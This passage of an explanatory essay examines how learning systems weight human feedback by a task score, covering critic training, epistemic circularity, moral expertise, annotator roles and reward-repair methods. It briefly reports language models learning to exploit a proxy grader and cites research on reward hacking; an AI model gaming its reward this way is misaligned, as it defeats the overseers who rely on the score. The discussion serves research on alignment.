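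Removing the flagged labels improved the results of every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. GPT-4 judged those results, so, as with the committee, the evidence of improvement is another language model's assessment.

### Critics that earn their reward from revisions

In all of these cases, the score might leave something out. A *critic*, a model that comments on another model's answer, allows a cleaner test because researchers can train it on mathematics problems with known answers. The score then leaves out nothing of value, so any gap between the usefulness of the critic's comments and their correctness must have another cause.

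Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, use two models. The *actor* answers a question, the critic judges the answer and comments on it, and the actor writes a revised answer. A program checks both answers. The researchers first rewarded the critic for the actor's results alone, and tried three versions of the reward:

| Original answer | Revised answer | Final correctness | Improvement | Correction bonus |
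|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It learned to protect right answers, but the actor did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards favour the same comments because they differ only by the score of the original answer, which is fixed before the critic comments.

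With the third reward, the critic became too aggressive. The actor fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. This is unsurprising because repairing a wrong answer adds 1 point, while spoiling a right one subtracts only 0.2. If a request for changes is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, then under the first two rewards it raises the critic's expected reward only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the third, it does so even when the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

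None of the three rewards depends directly on whether the critic judged the original answer correctly. A critic that marks a right answer as wrong still earns the full reward if the actor ignores the critique. Xi and colleagues found that each reward improved the critic's judgment of either right answers or wrong ones but worsened its judgment of the other kind.

Their results for Retroformer, an earlier method that rewards a critic for the actor's results, show that a critic can become more useful while judging answers less accurately, even when the score fully measures success at the task. With a small actor on AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, this training raised the accuracy of the revised answers from 46.5% to 51.2%, while the share of answers that the critic judged correctly fell from 62.0% to 58.4%. With a larger actor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy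 of the revised answers rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, while the critic's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.1%. These changes are small and did not appear on every test.

### Training judgment first

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if it is not, whatever the actor does next. In the second, it earns 1 point if the revised answer is correct and another 0.2 if its verdict is correct. A penalty in the second stage also limits how far the critic moves from its first-stage version.

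Compared with using no critic, the resulting critic raised the larger actor's accuracy by an average of 9.02 percentage points on three tests similar to the training data and 5.70 points on two less similar ones. CTRL, the strongest competing method on most of these tests, raised it by about 5.1 and 3.3 points, so *Critique-RL*'s advantage over CTRL was about 4 and 2.5 points. Its advantage was larger in judging whether answers were correct. On MATH, a set of harder problems, its critic judged 85.2% of the larger actor's answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for CTRL.

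The critic's ability to judge also had to be maintained after the first stage. When the researchers removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, the small critic's accuracy as a judge on AQuA fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, because training for usefulness had weakened a skill it already had.

Other projects reward critics for different things. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced CTRL, trains a critic of computer programs on whether the revised program works when run in an isolated environment. *RefCritic* (2025), like *Critique-RL*, rewards both correct verdicts and successful revisions. RCO, from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), rewards a critic according to how often a judge prefers the revised answers to the original. This method also suits tasks such as summarizing, which have no single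 right answer, but its score is inexact. If the judge overlooks a fault, a critic that points it out may earn nothing.

### From critics to people

Part of this problem would affect human reviewers too. Suppose two people review the larger actor's answers to GSM8K, about 76% of which are right before any feedback. One reviewer approves every answer without reading it. The other judges every answer correctly, but the actor can't use her explanations to fix its mistakes. Final accuracy is about 76% in both cases, so software that weighted the reviewers by results would treat them equally, even though only the second reviewer's judgments are reliable.

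This happens because a revised answer depends on the actor as well as the reviewer. A reviewer can lose credit because the actor is weak, or gain it because the actor ignored bad advice. Similarly, even if trip time were all that mattered, Ruth could give sound advice about a shortcut and have her feedback count for less because the robot took the corner clumsily.

The comparison is limited because training changed what the critics did, whereas software that weights people's feedback changes only how much that feedback counts. We shouldn't expect human reviewers to become conservative or aggressive in the same way unless they learn how the software grades them and adapt. The experiments also used fairly small models and mathematics problems, so they don't show how large the gap between usefulness and accuracy would be for people.

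The same problem can arise in other settings, but the remedy is harder to apply there. Xi and colleagues could train the critic's judgment separately because a program could check which answers were right. A developer could test human reviewers on the same problems and give the careful reviewer's feedback more weight. But no program can check whether a quick trip past the sideboard was a good one.

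## Can a score be a fair test of an adviser on values?

Ruth thinks a quick trip past the sideboard was a bad one, and timing it can't show whether she is right. People have a similar problem when they wonder whose moral advice to take. Philosophers have asked what could count as a test of a moral adviser, and why some tests that look convincing prove nothing.

### A gauge that confirms itself

In an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no reason to think it reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes how she checks it. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it. On the first day, the gauge reads full. Roxanne concludes from this that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she notes another success. After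 ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

Her conclusion is true, but her check could not have come out any other way, because even a gauge stuck on full would have scored ten out of ten.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, had already analysed this kind of reasoning, using the senses instead of a gauge. Suppose someone collects a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, finds that 97% of them are true, and infers that the senses are reliable. The check itself relies on the senses. To find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look, and if a camera was used, somebody has to look at the photograph.

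In the simplest kind of circular argument, the conclusion is one of the premises. Here the premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of the senses. But people can establish those premises only by using their senses, so anyone who relies on the argument already takes its conclusion for granted. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*.

Roxanne's case is puzzling because each step looks sound. She reads the dial correctly, the gauge is accurate, and generalizing from a good sample is usually safe. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* uses the case to discuss *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process. On that view, Roxanne's conclusion is justified, which Vogel took as a reason to reject reliabilism.

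### Where does Roxanne go wrong?

Barnett thinks the mistake happens on the first day. If Roxanne may believe the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads full, she may also believe the gauge is right. If she may believe this on each of ten days, she may believe the gauge made no errors, which is good evidence that it is reliable. These steps are hard to deny, so Barnett denies the starting point and argues that Roxanne needed a reason to think the gauge reliable before she believed any of its readings. Without one, she was not entitled to use the gauge either to check itself or to decide when to buy petrol.

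This answer faces a problem that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces back to the ancient sceptics. If we must know that a source is reliable before we trust it, and can learn this only by trusting some source, we can never start trusting any. Crispin Wright responds that we are entitled to rely on basic sources such as sight without evidence that they are reliable, since all inquiry would otherwise stop. Critics reply that this shows only that trusting our eyes is practical, not that our eyes are accurate.

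Another diagnosis is that Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been faulty. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only when she would not believe it if it were false. This condition explains Roxanne's failure well, but it also implies that people don't know some things they seem to know by ordinary generalization.

Another suggestion is that her argument could not persuade anyone who doubted the gauge, since a doubter would reject every reading it relies on. For the same reason, Roxanne could not use it to remove any doubt of her own. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article accepts both points but finds them incomplete, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge, and Roxanne just doesn't know whether it is reliable. According to the article, there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

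Alston defends epistemically circular arguments up to a point. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies believing that one is there, unless there is some reason for doubt, even if the observer hasn't first shown that sight is reliable. Then the premises about goldfinches and trees are justified, and together they can justify the conclusion. The argument could reassure people who rely on their senses but wonder whether they have good reason to, though it could not convince someone who truly doubted the senses.

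In a later book, Alston called such an argument "a stone instead of bread". Crystal-ball gazers could defend themselves the same way, because if their method were reliable, its own record would justify trusting it. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

### Grading the dipstick by the gauge

Score-based trust avoids Roxanne's mistake, which was to give her gauge a test it could not fail. The software compares Ruth's feedback with trip times from a clock, so she can fail its test.

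But the clock has the same problem as the shopkeeper's scales. Suppose Roxanne starts to doubt her gauge, buys a dipstick to check it, and records an error for the dipstick whenever the two differ. The dipstick could pass this test by agreeing with the gauge she doubts.

When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Suppose a gauge and a dipstick each show only whether a tank is more than half full. The gauge is right 80% of the time, the dipstick 90%, and their errors are independent. Only the gauge is right on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of days, and only the dipstick is right on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so when they differ, the dipstick is right 69% of the time. Blaming the dipstick every time would make sense only if the gauge were never wrong.

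Barnett's principle applies to designers who doubt their score. They have good reason to trust the clock to measure time, but no reason to trust it to measure how much a scratch matters.

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge independently by filling the tank and seeing how much fuel the pump delivers. Philosophers disagree about whether any comparable check exists for moral advice.

### Forecasters and moral advisers

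In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explained why it is difficult to test an adviser on values. If a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, anyone can go outside and see. People who couldn't make a shoe can still judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last. But suppose two moral philosophers disagree because one is a utilitarian, like Peter Singer, and the other is a Kantian, like Christine Korsgaard. Anyone deciding which is more reliable has to use their own moral judgment. Pierson and Gibert point out that the people who can identify a good adviser may therefore be the ones who least need advice.

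McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may be better at finding them. The problem is recognizing those people. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes an earlier paper in which McGrath says we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy".

Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that a moral expert needs more than knowledge. Other people must also have reason to trust what the expert tells them, and someone can have the knowledge without giving them that reason. Ruth could be right about the sideboard and still be unable to give the others good reason to take her word for it. In that case, they couldn't tell from her poor record whether she was right.

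Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes how a search for advisers can go wrong in a *cognitive island*, a field in which only experts can recognize other experts. Outsiders can't test expertise in the field directly, or indirectly through its links to another field. Particle physics is not an island. Few people can judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics likely islands. People with poor judgment in such a field tend to choose advisers who share and reinforce their errors, even if everyone is honest and careful.

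Grading by trip time can have the same effect. The software rates Ben higher because he ignores scratches, as trip time does, and his advice takes the robot closer to the furniture. Ruth then objects more often, which lowers her rating further. But Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island, because someone whose judgment is already fairly good can choose advisers who improve it. Similarly, in the two-teacher model, Ruth received a useful weight when the score tended to rise with what she valued.

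### The parts that can be tested

Much of what people call moral advice is partly factual. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of John, who wants to donate to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend which one that is. Evidence about the charities could show that the friend's answer was wrong. In pure moral deference, the two people know the same facts and are equally unbiased, but one still takes the other's word about what is right.

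Ruth's complaint has factual parts too. She may say that the robot touches the sideboard, that the varnish has worn through, or that a repair would show. The household could test her on all of these claims without agreeing on how much scratches matter. If she passed, they would know that she was observant and honest, but not whether protecting the sideboard was worth a delay.

Even without an independent check, people can also have reason to discount a moral opinion. Sherman points to opinions that depend on false information, bad arguments or bias. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade distorted their opponents' moral judgment. If Ben earned a bonus for every trip the robot completed, the others could reasonably discount his view that scratches don't matter. McGrath doubts that any current moral controversy is so one-sided, but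 Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes over same-sex marriage and equality between men and women are that one-sided. Neither offers a way to choose between people who are well informed, reason carefully and have nothing to gain.

*How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) accepts that we have no generally reliable way to tell which group has the right moral beliefs. It proposes a more modest role for philosophers, which is to work out what follows from views that might be right so that other people can choose between those views. This skill is easier to test, because people can check an adviser's reasoning without agreeing on values. For example, if an adviser argues that a household that protects its sideboard should also protect its table, people can check the argument even if they disagree about whether scratches matter.

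### Judging advice by its consequences

A more ambitious reply to McGrath is that moral advice has visible effects on the people who follow it. Suppose a woman in a close-knit village often advises her neighbours about family quarrels. If, in a high proportion of cases, their lives improve after they follow her advice and nothing else important has changed, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge. On this proposal, the villagers need some moral judgment to recognize an improvement, but so little that they can still learn from her. McGrath also allows for some feedback of this kind, such as unrest as evidence that a society is unjust.

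Whether this is an independent check depends on how people decide that a life has improved. Suppose two brothers have stopped speaking, and their family disagrees about which should apologize. The woman advises the elder to apologize, and a month later the brothers are friends again. Nearly everyone would call this an improvement, including relatives who had thought the younger brother was at fault. They can judge the result without agreeing on who owed the apology.

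The sideboard is different because Ben and Ruth disagree about how much a scratch matters. Suppose the household follows Ruth's advice for a month, during which the robot makes 300 trips. Each trip takes 20 seconds longer than before, for a total of 100 minutes, and the sideboard gets 50 fewer scratches. Ben and Ruth can agree on all of these figures. The advice made things better if avoiding a scratch is worth more than two minutes, and worse if it is worth less, so anyone who judges the month a success or a failure is taking a side in their disagreement. Software that measures only trip time counts a scratch as zero, which favors Ben's view.

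Good moral advice can also make the person who follows it worse off. Someone who returns a lost wallet full of cash on a friend's advice ends up poorer, while a stranger benefits. If we judge advisers only by how their advisees' lives go, we will therefore underrate those who recommend sacrifices. People may also get used to a loss. If the household stopped noticing the scratches after a year, the scratches may never have mattered much, or the household may have lowered its standards.

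Even so, the quality of people's lives is a much broader standard than trip time. By that standard, the end of arguments about the furniture could count as a benefit of Ruth's advice, though it could not count toward the robot's score.

McGrath suggests another kind of record, based on how people's opinions change. If two people have often disagreed, and one has usually adopted the other's view after more experience or reflection, we have reason to expect the same next time. Suppose the others once dismissed Ruth's worries about a rug, a lamp and a door frame, but later agreed with her about all three. They would have some reason to take her seriously about the sideboard. People may do well on this test by being persuasive rather than right, but it allows a disagreement to count in the dissenter's favour.

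### Three roles for annotators

The analogy with moral expertise is limited because the target, V, is what the people in the household want, not the true moral theory. Ruth is one of those people. She is normally the best source on what she wants, and as a member of the household she may also have a right to help decide what the robot does.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a similar distinction for the annotators whose judgments developers use to train language models. Annotators can have any of three roles:

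- *Extension*: They apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Designers who disagree with an answer are free to overrule it.
- *Evidence*: They tell the designers something about the world. This may be an ordinary fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive.
- *Authority*: They help to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. The designers then have reason to follow their decision even if they disagree with it.

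Coyne argues that a single annotator is unlikely to have authority. A group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agreed to let them decide. Ruth has a more direct claim to a say because the robot works in her home.

The next table lists the main consequences Coyne draws from each role. Evidence has two rows because facts and preferences call for different methods.

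| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers or with one another | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Proportions |
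| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

The same votes can mean different things depending on the role they play. Suppose nine people independently judge whether a dose is safe, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, so keeping only the majority's answer makes sense. Now suppose developers want to know what share of a population finds a joke offensive, and the true share is 70%. If nine randomly chosen members vote, a majority will call the joke offensive about 90% of the time, but keeping only the majority's answer would hide the 30% of the population who don't find it offensive.

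The roles also call for different weights. For extension, designers can reasonably give more weight to annotators who tend to judge as the designers do. For factual evidence, they can weight annotators by their accuracy on similar questions with known answers, as in Cooke's model. For evidence about preferences, the weights should make the sample resemble the population. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only 5% of the annotators, each of their answers should get four times its original weight, however often they disagree with everyone else. For authority, equal votes are a natural starting point, although Coyne allows that fairness may require extra weight for a minority group.

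### When developers mix the roles

Developers have used all three approaches, often without naming them. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Anthropic researchers that year mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement, which fits the evidence approach. A method called jury learning comes closer to authority because it lets a developer choose which groups of annotators determine a classifier's decisions, and in what proportions.

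Projects have problems when they combine incompatible roles. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards will learn much less after removing annotators who disagree with the developer. Vague instructions can also mix the roles. If annotators are told only to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, some may try to follow company policy while others follow their own consciences or guess what most people think. Coyne also warns that a company that claims it deferred to the public, but kept overruling its annotators, may seem less responsible for the results than it is.

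Two reasons for trusting a judgment can sometimes be combined. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. Authority and extension cannot be combined in this way, because choosing people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that their authority depends on.

Trusting advisers according to a score can confuse their roles without anyone intending it. Designers ask people what they value, as if they wanted evidence about preferences or were offering a share in the decision. The software then gives more weight to people whose feedback improves the designers' score, which would be appropriate only if those people were there to extend the designers' views.

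### Asking separate questions

Coyne advises developers to divide an annotation task into separate dimensions and choose a suitable role for each. The choice depends mainly on what could settle the question:

- Whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug is a question of fact, so it calls for evidence from people who know.
- Whether it is offensive to repeat the words of a song depends on a community's standards, so it calls for evidence about preferences.
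- Whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and the company can reasonably decide for itself, so extension is suitable.
- Whether it should take a position on a political controversy affects the public, so Coyne recommends giving representatives authority over the decision.

This costs more than collecting one overall rating, and it doesn't settle how much each dimension should count. Coyne replies that a single rating already depends on some weighting of the dimensions, but the weighting is unstated. Developers can treat the weighting as a separate question and ask whether to settle it by their own judgment, by evidence or by a decision of representatives.

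Ruth's disapproval button combines at least three questions. The first is whether the robot touched the sideboard, which a camera could answer. The second is how much the people in the house mind, which someone could find out by asking them. The third is whether to accept slower trips, which is for the household to decide. If the robot's makers asked these questions separately, they could check Ruth's eyesight without using the result to decide how much her wishes count.

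### When the score is a fair test

A score is a fair test of people who give evidence about something it measures, as Ben does when he says which way is quicker. Ruth's advice about means can be tested the same way. If she says that a route through the pantry would save time, it is fair for the software to check whether it does.

The method also suits extension, provided that the score reflects the designers' considered view. Suppose the designers have seen the scratched sideboard and decided, after thinking about it, that they still want speed. An annotator whose job is to apply their view, but who keeps penalizing scratches, is doing the job badly. The household may still object to the designers' decision, but the software is measuring what the designers intended.

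Designers who collect feedback because they may have forgotten something have not reached such a view. They may also want the robot to do whatever the household wants. In that case, under Coyne's framework, they should choose annotators who understand the household, and trip time would be the wrong test even though the designers wrote the score themselves.

Trip time can't test someone who gives evidence about preferences, but another measure might. If Ruth predicts that most of the household would accept a delay of 20 seconds, a vote can show whether she is right. But even if she is a poor judge of the others' preferences, she could still be the best source on her own.

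When people have the authority to decide what a system should value, trusting their feedback according to whether it improves task scores defeats the purpose of asking them. A town might let its residents vote on speed limits but halve the vote of anyone whose choices lengthen journeys. Residents who want slower traffic near the school would soon have little say, although the town held the vote to find out whether people would accept longer journeys. The town could still disqualify someone for voting twice or filling in the ballot at random, because neither reason depends on which speed limit the person wanted.

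## What would let feedback correct the score?

The town could fix its vote on speed limits by counting every ballot equally, so that residents' choices could change the limits. Similarly, a learning machine would need a procedure that lets people's objections change the score, however reliable the score makes those people seem. Researchers have proposed several such procedures. Each needs some standard for telling good feedback from bad, and if feedback can't correct that standard, the procedure only moves the circularity instead of removing it.

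### When a low rating points to the reward

The simplest remedy is to read the existing ratings differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* suggests that managers investigate when the software rates a trainer as unreliable. If the trainer is at fault, the manager can explain the task again or replace them. If the set-up is at fault, the manager can review the reward function and the list of states and actions until the agent's behaviour matches the feedback. Ruth's low rating is then evidence that trip time is a poor score as well as evidence that Ruth is a poor trainer.

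The suggestion works only if a manager reads the report. The algorithm uses its ratings immediately, so it could already be reversing Ruth's feedback by then. The paper's experiments kept the reward fixed, so they did not test this use of the ratings.

A manager could look at the pattern of objections to decide whether the raters or the score is at fault. Random errors are scattered across trips, while objections to something the score omits recur in the same circumstances, even among people who haven't consulted one another. Suppose three people separately rate 100 trips, and each presses the wrong button 10% of the time. All three would object to the same trip by accident about once in 1,000 trips. If they all object to the same 30 trips, and the robot passed the sideboard on each of them, slips can't be the explanation. Software that graded the raters by trip time would still classify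 all three as bad teachers.

This test shows that there is a systematic pattern, but not who is right. The participants who told Scherf and colleagues' robot to sort objects by colour were consistent and agreed with one another, but were wrong about the researchers' rule. If only Ruth minds the scratches, the manager has just her consistency to go on, and she would also be consistent if she had firmly misunderstood. The pattern is a reason to ask her, and it breaks the circle only if her answer can lead to a new reward.

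### Corrections the robot can't explain

Some robots can run a version of this test themselves. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The arm has a list of features that people might care about, such as its distance from the table. After each push, the software calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the person pushed straight down, the actual push was close to the smallest one, so wanting the arm nearer the table explains it well. If the person pushed mostly sideways, most of the push had no effect on the listed features, so the person may have wanted something that isn't on the list.

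The robot then learns from each correction in proportion to the probability that the robot's features explain that correction. In one demonstration, a person kept turning a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. An ordinary learning method wrongly attributed the corrections to a preference about that distance, and the arm began to oscillate. The new method barely changed the robot's estimate of what the person wanted.

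This avoids false lessons, but it has the same practical effect as distrust, because the robot learns little from the person it can't understand. Ruth wouldn't get the blame, but the robot would keep scraping the sideboard. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, calls learning less "a first step" and says a robot should ideally identify the missing features too. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot with many features can find some explanation for almost any single correction. It may then mistake a missing feature for slight noise until it has received far more corrections than any one explanation can fit.

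In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that can't explain a correction asks the person to teach it the missing feature by guiding it from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach a robot arm to stay away from a laptop, for example, someone starts the arm above the laptop and moves it away a few times. A neural network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot adds it to its reward. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes how the robot can then use the unexplained correction to set the new feature's weight. Ruth could lead the household robot from the sideboard to the middle of the room, and the robot could then learn from her old complaints.

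Two papers from 2026 try to make such teaching less ambiguous. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot says which feature it is unsure about before it requests a demonstration. This helps only if the feature is already on its list. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, an object moves while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the correction. Ruth could pull the sideboard away from the robot's path to show that she doesn't object to the path itself.

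These methods avoid the circularity because a correction that conflicts with the reward can add a feature to it. But they also trust the teacher about which features belong in the reward, so a confused teacher could add a useless one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava example, starts from the designer's side. A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of its goal. Here it treats the function as a clue to what the designer wants, and interprets the clue in light of the places the designer had in mind:

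1. The robot considers many possible true rewards.
2. For each one, it works out how well the written reward would have served the designer in the original test setting.
3. It gives more probability to the true rewards under which the written one would have worked well there.
4. In a new place, it chooses a plan that does well even under the least favourable of the rewards that remain likely.

In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward R* writes down the reward R is proportional to:

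exp(β × average R* of the behaviour that R produces in the test setting)

Here β is how good the robot assumes people are at designing rewards. The test setting had dirt and grass but no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. The robot is therefore uncertain about the value of lava and avoids it.

In tests of this method on maps that were 5% lava, the robot crossed lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed began to give different readings for lava. It performed less well when it relied on a classifier that was trained only on the familiar kinds of ground and sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

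The household robot could use the same reasoning. Suppose its makers tested it in a flat with no furniture near its routes, and it treats a scrape as equally likely to lose 0 or 5 points. The short route gains 1 point at best and loses 4 at worst, so a cautious robot takes the detour. If Ruth then objects to a scrape, and she is right 80% of the time, her objection is evidence about the reward and raises the probability that scrapes lose 5 points from 50% to 80%. But if the software had estimated her reliability from trip times and set it at 20%, the same objection would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, and the circularity would return.

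Another limit of the method is that a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even good things like the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. They expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method can also mistake an oversight for a decision. If the makers had tested the robot in a furnished house and failed to notice the scratches, the robot would infer that they didn't mind them.

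Later researchers have questioned two of its assumptions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that it assumes the true reward is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that it also assumes the written reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the original setting, which the rewards in that paper's own tests did not do.

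That paper's method learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of trips and adds it to the written reward. In the notation V = M + U, the correction estimates U. The robot makes one trip using its current reward and another using an ordinary reference policy, and a person says which is better. If the person prefers the trip with the lower reward, the software could raise that trip's reward or lower the other's. It favours lowering the other's, because written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much. So if Ruth preferred the detour, the robot would learn that the dining room was worth less, rather than start to value long routes in general.

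On four simulated tasks, including the traffic and diabetes problems that Laidlaw and colleagues used, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried. It usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true reward, so the experiments show that good feedback can repair a bad score, but not that the method can identify good feedback.

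### Sending disagreements to people

Comparisons cost money, so developers want to collect them where the score is most likely to be wrong. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues measure conflict between a language model and a reward model in two ways. Both start with several answers to the same prompt, usually eight.

The first measure compares how much the two models favour a single answer. The software converts the reward, and the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the answer, into standard deviations from their averages for that prompt. It then takes the size of the difference:

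conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

An answer with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 below has a conflict of 2.

The second measure, the ranking score, compares the two models' rankings of all the answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs. If the models agree on the order of 10 pairs and disagree on 18, the score is (10 − 18) / 28, or about −0.29. The score ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The method selects prompts with a low ranking score and a high average conflict.

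For the safety test, the researchers trained the language model on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with only one in common, so each had large gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the conflicts in place of people, and a separate reward model then scored the results. The table gives these scores at the strictest threshold for selecting conflicts.

| Task | No new judgments | Same number of judgments, chosen at random | Judgments on conflicts |
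|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is safer) | 3.92 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Judging the conflicts worked better than judging random answers. The researchers report that stricter thresholds gave better results with fewer judgments, and they credit this to the choice of conflicts. But random selection also gave better results with fewer judgments, improving from 2.04 to −1.46 on safety, so something besides the choice of conflicts must have helped.

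Score-based trust settles a disagreement between a person and the score in advance, by lowering the person's weight. This method instead uses the disagreement to prompt a question, and the answer can change the reward model. In the household example, the software would collect the trips that scored well but drew an objection, and show them to the people who live there. This would avoid the circularity as long as nobody weights their answers by trip time. The software would still miss any trip that nobody had objected to.

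### Fresh judgments during training

Even a well-repaired score can fail later, because training leads a model towards behaviour that nobody had judged when the score was made. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore keep going back to an expert for feedback. Their tasks were "fuzzy", meaning that no program can check the answer. Two small models did the tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment. The score came from a proxy, a grader based on the same model that did the task. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, writing detailed comments and giving marks out of 100.

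In the basic procedure, the model trains against the proxy while the expert periodically marks a sample of about 100 answers. If the expert's marks have fallen significantly, training stops. The expert then comments on fresh answers, the researchers use the comments to update the proxy, and training resumes. The timing of the stop matters because the researchers found it hard to undo the damage once a model had learned to exploit the proxy.

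Training directly on the expert's marks raised those marks by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgments it needed than direct training.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the proxy's instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
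| Retraining the proxy on comments, lighter version | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Retraining the proxy on comments, heavier version | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, using twice as many judgments as the lighter version | 

For the research plans, rewriting the proxy's instructions worked no better than leaving them unchanged. The retrained proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's marks to fall.

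A proxy that learned only from the expert's marks went wrong within 200 training steps after every update, while one that learned only from the written comments did about as well as one that had both. Ruth's button has the same weakness as the marks, which show that the expert disliked a story but, unlike comments, can't explain why.

Ye and Benton also tried selecting answers by how much the proxy and the expert disagreed about them. This worked no better than selecting at random, but they tested it only for updating the proxy's instructions, which can take just five or ten examples. Given this result and the doubts about the earlier one, it is unclear how much developers gain by concentrating on disagreements.

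This procedure removes the circularity for the proxy, because the expert can always overrule it. The expert then becomes the standard, which nothing in the procedure can correct. In these experiments the expert was a single model with one set of preferences, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. A household would have to decide whose comments to use before starting.

### Checking and paying annotators

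If people's judgments are to correct the score, developers need to know that those people are paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to check. They rule out judging annotators by the finished model's performance, because developers pool everyone's labels and can learn little about any one person from the result. They model an annotator as choosing carefully on a share η of the items and flipping a coin on the rest.

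One check is to have an expert label some of the same items. This works badly when honest people differ. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a careful annotator and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. On three of the four real datasets studied, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator to get a reasonably reliable result. A company that could afford that might as well have the experts do the labelling, and it would still need a way to check them.

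The other check is to show annotators some items twice and see whether they give the same answer. If δ measures how often a careful person's choice is effectively random the second time, the expected agreement is:

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, someone who is always careful agrees with their earlier answers 95% of the time. The rate is 86% for someone who is careful on 80% of items, and 50% for someone who always flips a coin. Ruth would pass this test easily, because it compares her answers only with her own earlier ones.

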